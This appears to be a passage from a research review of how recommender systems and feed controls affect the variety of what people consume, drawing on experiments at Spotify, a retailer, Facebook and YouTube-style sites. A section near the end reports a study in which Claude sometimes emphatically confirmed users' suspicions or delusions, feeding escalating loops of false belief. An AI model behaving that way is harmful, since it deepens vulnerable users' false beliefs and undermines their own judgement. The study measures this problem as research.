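If clicks are an imperfect guide, a platform could rank a feed by what people say matters to them. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did this with posts from people's own X feeds, again using a language model to label values. In their first experiment, 141 participants compared X's ranking with one that favoured a value they held strongly. Participants correctly identified the value-based feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

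In the second experiment, 250 people set sliders for the values they wanted to see more or less of, and later tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. They succeeded 63.4% of the time. Someone who recognised the feed in 27% of trials and guessed in the rest would get the same score. People who changed a single slider did better (72.6%) than those who changed several (61.5%).

The value-based ranking had almost no relation to X's own, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 when participants could use all the sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the value-based feed, but did not test whether it left them better off.

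People may also choose values they admire over ones they would enjoy living with. In *Alexandria* (2025), participants choosing values for re-ranking a feed often wanted more "knowledge, informativeness" (72.3%) and "wisdom" (54.5%). These choices may show what they would want on reflection or how they like to think of themselves. It would help to know how many were still using the same settings three months later.

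Written instructions have a different weakness: people leave a lot out. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described a feed they would like. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post, or to writing a second description with similar guidance but no interview. The system built feeds from both of each person's descriptions, using real Bluesky posts, and showed the feeds side by side.

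After the interview, 48% of people preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the one based on their original description, and 23% were neutral. Among those who only rewrote their description, preferences split almost evenly. The interview helped most when the first description left out more specific preferences. One participant began by asking for unbiased, well-sourced news and ended with a long specification that favoured calm updates about the United States and penalised posts without a link.

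A person's first statement of what they want may be no more considered than a click. Popowski and colleagues think that people tend to describe feeds by topic because existing platforms work that way. If so, these descriptions are partly a product of the feeds people already use. In the interview, the language model suggests possibilities and writes the final specification, so some of the resulting preferences may have started as its suggestions, even if people liked the posts.

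*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues against replacing behavioural data with stated preferences, because people often know what they prefer without knowing why. It recommends that platforms use both, along with other signals such as search queries.

### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Facebook now combines clicks with stated preferences. On 13 October 2026, its owner, Meta, announced a control that lets people describe their interests in their own words. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports Meta's explanation that the system combines these instructions with existing signals, and that recommendations can change within the same session. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks what happens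 when an instruction conflicts with what the person does next.

A system that Meta researchers described two months earlier suggests one answer, although they don't say that it is the one Facebook released. In Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Shape Your Feed*, a language model keeps a written profile of what a person has asked for and scores each post by how well it fits. The system removes any post whose fit falls below a threshold, and ranks the rest by:

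final score = α × fit with instructions + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The weight α determines how much the instructions count, and Xu and colleagues don't give its value. Suppose it is 0.4, and Maya asks for more opera and less celebrity gossip. The table shows invented scores for an opera clip and for a tour of an actor's house, which only partly counts as gossip.

| Post | Fit | Predicted engagement | Final score |
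|---|---|---|---|
| Opera clip | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| House tour, when she gives the instruction | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| House tour, after she watches a few like it | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

At first, the opera clip ranks higher. After Maya watches a few house tours, the next tour ranks above the clip, though she has not withdrawn her instruction. If the threshold were −0.1, the system would remove the tour no matter how many she had watched. So the answer to Trattner's question depends on two numbers that users can't see. Xu and colleagues also mention a retention window for stored preferences but don't give its length, so an instruction may eventually lapse.

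They tested the system for several months on a random subset of adult users in the United States and Canada. To keep the interface comparable, they had participants give feedback by tapping suggested reasons on a post instead of writing their own instructions. Dislikes fell by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70%, while a measure of people taking up new interests rose by 0.16%. Offering the suggested reasons without changing the ranking produced no significant improvement in any of these. The test therefore shows that acting on explicit feedback slightly reduces the number of posts people reject, but not whether people are more satisfied when the system follows their instructions rather than their later behaviour.

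When a user's clicks contradict an earlier request, it isn't obvious which the recommender should follow. If Maya watches gossip after asking for less of it, she may have given in to an impulse, changed her mind, or wanted to check whether a rumour was true, and the log looks the same in each case. Trattner proposes that an explicit request to pause or remove a topic should hold for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer request to "show less" can adapt to behaviour. Holding to explicit requests protects people from their own lapses, and the trial of self-imposed limits suggests that many would welcome it. But it could also bind someone to an instruction they wrote in half a minute and no longer agree with.

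A platform could reduce that risk by telling Maya that she has watched a dozen gossip clips since requesting fewer, and asking whether she wants to keep or drop the instruction. The timing of the question would matter, because her answer at midnight, with another clip loading, may be as impulsive as the clicks it is supposed to explain.

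## Evidence from live platforms

Two large field experiments on recommendations and variety had nearly opposite results. On Spotify, personalised recommendations made each listener's podcasts less varied and different listeners' podcasts less alike. At a large retailer, recommendations concentrated sales on fewer kinds of product, while individual shoppers bought about as wide a range as before. The experiments used different comparisons, which probably explains much of the conflict.

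### Podcast recommendations on Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, all the users saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For about half of them, a neural network picked the podcasts using each user's music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

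Holtz and colleagues found that personalised recommendations raised podcast streams per user by 29%, entirely because more people tried podcasts. They measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations. Some of those people would not have listened without personalisation, so the two groups of listeners are hard to compare. But the estimated drop for people who would have listened either way was almost the same, at 11.3%. Listeners also became less alike, as the typical distance between one person's mix of categories and the group's average mix rose by 6%.

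The experiment found that personalisation reduced individual variety among listeners but raised it by 21% across all users. The overall figure rose because people who stream nothing have an entropy of zero, and personalisation reduced their number.

The category labels also make the result harder to interpret, because some of the measured narrowing could come from recommending podcasts with fewer labels. Podcast makers choose their own labels, and a stream of a podcast with four labels counts as a quarter of a stream in each category. One stream of such a podcast gives an entropy of 1.39, while one stream of a podcast with a single label gives 0. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the narrowing came from this difference.

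Entropy was also 3.3% lower for streams that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search or a user's library. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for on their own. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the home page, saved it, and played later episodes from their library.

The researchers then followed users until mid-July. The effects on listening and variety shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. This counts against lasting preference drift, but the exposure was slight. The row of podcasts vanished as soon as a person streamed or followed any podcast, and the recommendations never updated, so there was no feedback loop to observe.

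### Product recommendations at a retailer

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) uses data from an experiment on the Canadian website of a major North American retailer, covering 1.1 million visitors over two weeks in August 2013. About three-quarters of the visitors saw no recommendation panel. The rest saw a panel on each product page showing either what people who viewed the item had also viewed or what people who bought it had also bought.

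The table compares the purchase-based panel with no panel. A product type is a narrow category, such as speakers or desktop computers.

| | No panel | Purchase-based panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales from the top product type | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Share of sales from the top five | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Other types that buyers of the top type also bought | 43 | 61 |
| Items per buyer | 2.44 | 2.56 |

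Sales were more concentrated with either panel than without one, and the purchase-based panel had the stronger effect. Shoppers combined more types of product, but similar shoppers tended to explore the same ones. This resembles the diversity paradox that Fleder and Hosanagar found in simulations. Less popular products sold more than they did without a panel, but popular products gained even more, so the less popular ones lost market share.

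The evidence on individual shoppers is weaker. Lee and Hosanagar calculated each person's Gini coefficient over every product type on the site, so someone who buys two or three items scores almost 1, whatever the items are. The average for purchases was about 0.998 in all three groups, and most of the small differences were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports claims about total sales much better than the claim that individuals' choices did not narrow.

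### Why the experiments disagree

Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the algorithms, settings and measures of diversity differ. The comparison groups matter at least as much. Spotify compared personalised recommendations with a list of hits, whereas the retailer compared showing a recommendation panel with showing none.

Suppose Maya would listen to three categories of podcast if the app suggested nothing, five if it showed her a list of hits, and four if it showed her a personalised list. An experiment like Spotify's, which compares personalisation with a list of hits, would show her listening narrowing from five categories to four, while one like the retailer's, which compares it with no suggestions, would show it broadening from three to four. Similarly, people who all see the same hits will probably choose similar things, so giving each person a personalised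 list should make their choices less alike, even if they would have differed more with no list.

Evidence from Netflix also suggests that replacing a popularity ranking with a recommender can increase variety. Zielnicki and colleagues use a model of viewing choices to predict that replacing Netflix's current recommender with a popularity ranking would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse. Switching to matrix factorisation would cut engagement by 4% and also reduce diversity. These are predictions about systems that Netflix did not put in place.

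Individual narrowing also occurs outside Spotify. According to Holtz and colleagues, a field experiment by Claussen and colleagues (2019) found that personalisation on a website reduced the variety of what each person consumed, including in sections that were not personalised.

### Reducing exposure on Facebook

Kalimeris and colleagues, whose theory predicts that a recommender will keep amplifying a person's tastes, also tested a way to weaken this feedback loop on Facebook. They selected people for whom "borderline nudity", meaning mild content that broke no rules, made up on average more than 25% of the videos the recommender showed them over a week. For about 37,000 of these people, the researchers cut the scores of borderline videos to a tenth of their usual value. Another 37,000 kept the ordinary ranking.

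Over three weeks, people in the first group saw progressively less borderline content than the others. Their likes, comments and other interactions across all content rose by up to 2%. Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that echo chambers can give people a bad experience, and that breaking them up can improve it.

Another possible reason for the rise is that people watch borderline videos but are reluctant to like or comment on them where friends can see. Showing them other videos could then increase interactions without making anyone happier. The growing gap in exposure is consistent with a feedback loop, since people who see fewer borderline videos give the system fewer signals of interest in them. But the test didn't separate the loop's effect from the direct effect of the lower scores.

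The experiment tested the effect of reducing exposure to certain content. Facebook decided which content to show less of and to whom, and participants gained no new control over their feeds. The results also don't show whether participants' viewing became more varied overall or whether they lost interest in borderline videos. Restoring the normal scores and observing what participants did next would have helped answer the second question.

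### Changed viewing but not changed opinions

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether politically slanted recommendations change people's views. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, then came back a week later to watch videos on that issue. They watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations.

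The researchers used recommendations from YouTube but changed the mix. In the balanced version, two of the four recommended videos took the same side as the video the person had just watched, compared with three in the slanted version.

The slanted recommendations affected what people watched. If participants had chosen at random, the slanted version would have shifted their choices about 12 percentage points towards their own side. The actual shift was 6 points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Most of the estimated effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, in which slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a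 conservative video by 0.05.

In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on attitudes than sequences that stayed equally extreme throughout. But moderates' views depended on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos, which shows that the survey could detect persuasion.

These are good reasons to doubt that a short session of slanted recommendations changes many people's political opinions, but they are weaker evidence about whether recommendations narrow what people watch. Every video in a session was about the same issue, so nobody's range of subjects could shrink. The recommendations depended on the current video, not the person's history, so the system was not learning from its users. The measured outcome was people's opinions about policy, not what they wanted to watch. A person could start watching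 videos about gun rights every night without changing their view of gun laws.

In the experiments, people given more videos from one side watched more from that side, which is a form of narrowing within a single session. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that months or years of exposure might also change opinions.

### Listening histories and automated accounts

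Observational studies can cover much longer periods, but the people in them decide how much to rely on recommendations. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured diversity by how closely related a listener's songs were. Listening from recommendations was less diverse than listening that people initiated themselves. People whose listening became more diverse over time also shifted from recommendations towards finding music on their own.

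Both patterns could arise even if recommendations had no effect on taste. Someone who wants two hours of quiet piano music while working may choose a recommended playlist because it provides that. Someone who becomes curious about Brazilian music may start searching for it, so the curiosity causes the move away from recommendations. In a randomised experiment, Anderson and colleagues also found that recommendations were more effective for users with less diverse listening. This is consistent with narrow tastes being easier to serve, but it doesn't show that recommendations made them narrow.

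Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Follow the guides* (2021) sorted users of music platforms into four types and compared the effects of recommendations by algorithms and by human editors. The two could have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of user. The study also compared people's listening with what popular French radio stations played. The stations usually repeated songs more, but they often played more songs by less popular artists.

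Researchers can separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices by using bots, automated accounts that follow fixed rules. The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing viewers, new study concludes* describes how Homa Hosseinmardi's team gave bots the watch histories of nearly 88,000 real users. Some bots then followed YouTube's recommendations and others ignored them. Relying only on recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average, which suggests that users' own choices accounted for much of the partisan content they watched.

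Other audits are less reassuring. One, cited by Liu and colleagues, used 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube directed right-wing users towards ideologically extreme content, although extremity increased only slightly from one video to the next. Neither kind of audit can detect preference drift, because bots have no tastes that could change.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that such distortion has occurred. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. They used a language model to rate the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, "severe" includes cases in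 which Claude confirmed a delusion. For actions, it means that a user handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Signs of a value judgement that wasn't the user's own | None found |
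| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Small percentages can still mean many people. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the top row would amount to 76,000.

Some conversations formed a feedback loop. A user would mention a suspicion, such as being under surveillance, and Claude would emphatically confirm it. The user then built on that and asked for more confirmation. Most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs escalated in this way. Conversations in which users left value judgements or actions to Claude were usually more stable, with users returning for a verdict or a script at each step.

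The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether people became more dependent over time or whether Claude's advice made different people's choices more alike. It also deliberately excludes some losses of agency, counting the loss of a skill only if the person needs it to understand the world, judge what matters or act on their values. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regretted sending a message might never return to tell Claude. Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as mild would still be within one level.

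Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in over 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The new models Anthropic released around that time may have contributed, as may a change in which users left ratings.

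Because users tended to rate these conversations highly, the researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and is used to help train assistants. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The replies it chose were about as disempowering as the average reply, so a single round of selection with this model would have neither amplified nor corrected the problem.

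### Other reasons choices might narrow

A person's choices can narrow without any influence from a recommender. Someone new to podcasts may try a dozen in the first month and keep the three they like. In a log, this looks the same as a recommender reducing variety. Changes in the catalogue can also affect what people choose. If a streaming service loses the rights to most of its documentaries, its subscribers will watch fewer of them however it ranks titles. If a podcast app adds thousands of true-crime shows, its users may become more alike because there is more true crime to find.

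Random assignment accounts for these explanations because both groups have time to settle in, and both choose from the same changing catalogue. It also accounts for self-selection if researchers compare everyone they assigned, not only those who used the recommendations. But the experiments at Spotify, the retailer and Facebook lasted only two or three weeks. Lee and Hosanagar acknowledge that a short test can overstate an effect if people respond enthusiastically to a new feature and then lose interest. A short test can also miss an effect that takes months to build up.

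Longer follow-up can be harder to interpret because the platform may change in the meantime. After the Spotify experiment, the number of podcasts on users' home pages varied considerably from month to month. The effects may have faded partly because of changes to the app, although these applied to both groups.

### Finding people who don't use a recommender

To measure the total effect of recommenders, researchers need a comparison group that chooses without them. Lee and Hosanagar suggest that a lack of such groups may be why earlier research on sales diversity reached no consensus. Their control group saw no recommendation panel, which makes the experiment unusually useful. But those shoppers could still use the site's search tool, and recommendations on other sites may have influenced what they came to buy.

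Spotify's comparison group was further from this ideal. Besides the list of popular podcasts, its members had a home page arranged by algorithms and human editors. Spotify also reused fixed groups of users across experiments, so people in the same group had been through the same earlier tests. Some groups were "long-term hold outs" that took no part in home page experiments and did not see the row of podcasts. Comparing them with the other users could have shown the effect of having the row at all, but Holtz and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

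Switching off recommendations for a few weeks doesn't create an unexposed group either, because long-time users keep any tastes and habits the recommender gave them. If it has already narrowed everyone's tastes, the groups with and without recommendations may look much the same, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the recommender had no effect. The chronological feed in the Twitter ranking study has a similar weakness, because some users may have found the accounts they follow through Twitter's suggestions.

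New users are better subjects for an experiment. The participants in Spotify's study had never streamed a podcast on the service, so its earlier podcast recommendations had probably had little influence on them. A platform could randomly assign new users to different recommenders, or to search alone, and keep those assignments for a year. Even then, friends who use the ordinary version would pass on some of its recommendations.

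### How the data compare with the simulations

The retailer's results agree fairly well with simulations in which recommendations concentrate total consumption without narrowing each person's choices. They also support the finding that the effect depends on the algorithm, since the purchase-based panel concentrated sales more than the view-based one. Barlacchi and colleagues found an even larger difference between algorithms in simulations on Amazon data.

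In Spotify's experiment, individual listening became less varied while listening across the group became more varied, which conflicts with the diversity paradox. Everyone in the experiment received recommendations, so the results don't refute simulations that compare having a recommender with having none. Fleder and Hosanagar had already predicted that total diversity could rise when a recommender replaces a best-seller list.

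The evidence conflicts more sharply with drift models, in which exposure changes what people want. The effects on podcast listening faded after the experiment, and slanted videos changed what people watched much more than their opinions. Both results fit better with models in which people have fixed tastes and choose from whatever they are shown. Supporters of drift models can reply that two weeks of podcast suggestions, or 23 minutes of video, is far too little exposure for a fair test.

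None of these experiments shows whether narrowing grows as a recommender keeps retraining on choices it has influenced. The retailer's system came closest because it retrained every three days, but two weeks allowed only four or five rounds, far fewer than in the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues. It also learned from all the site's visitors, most of whom never saw its suggestions.
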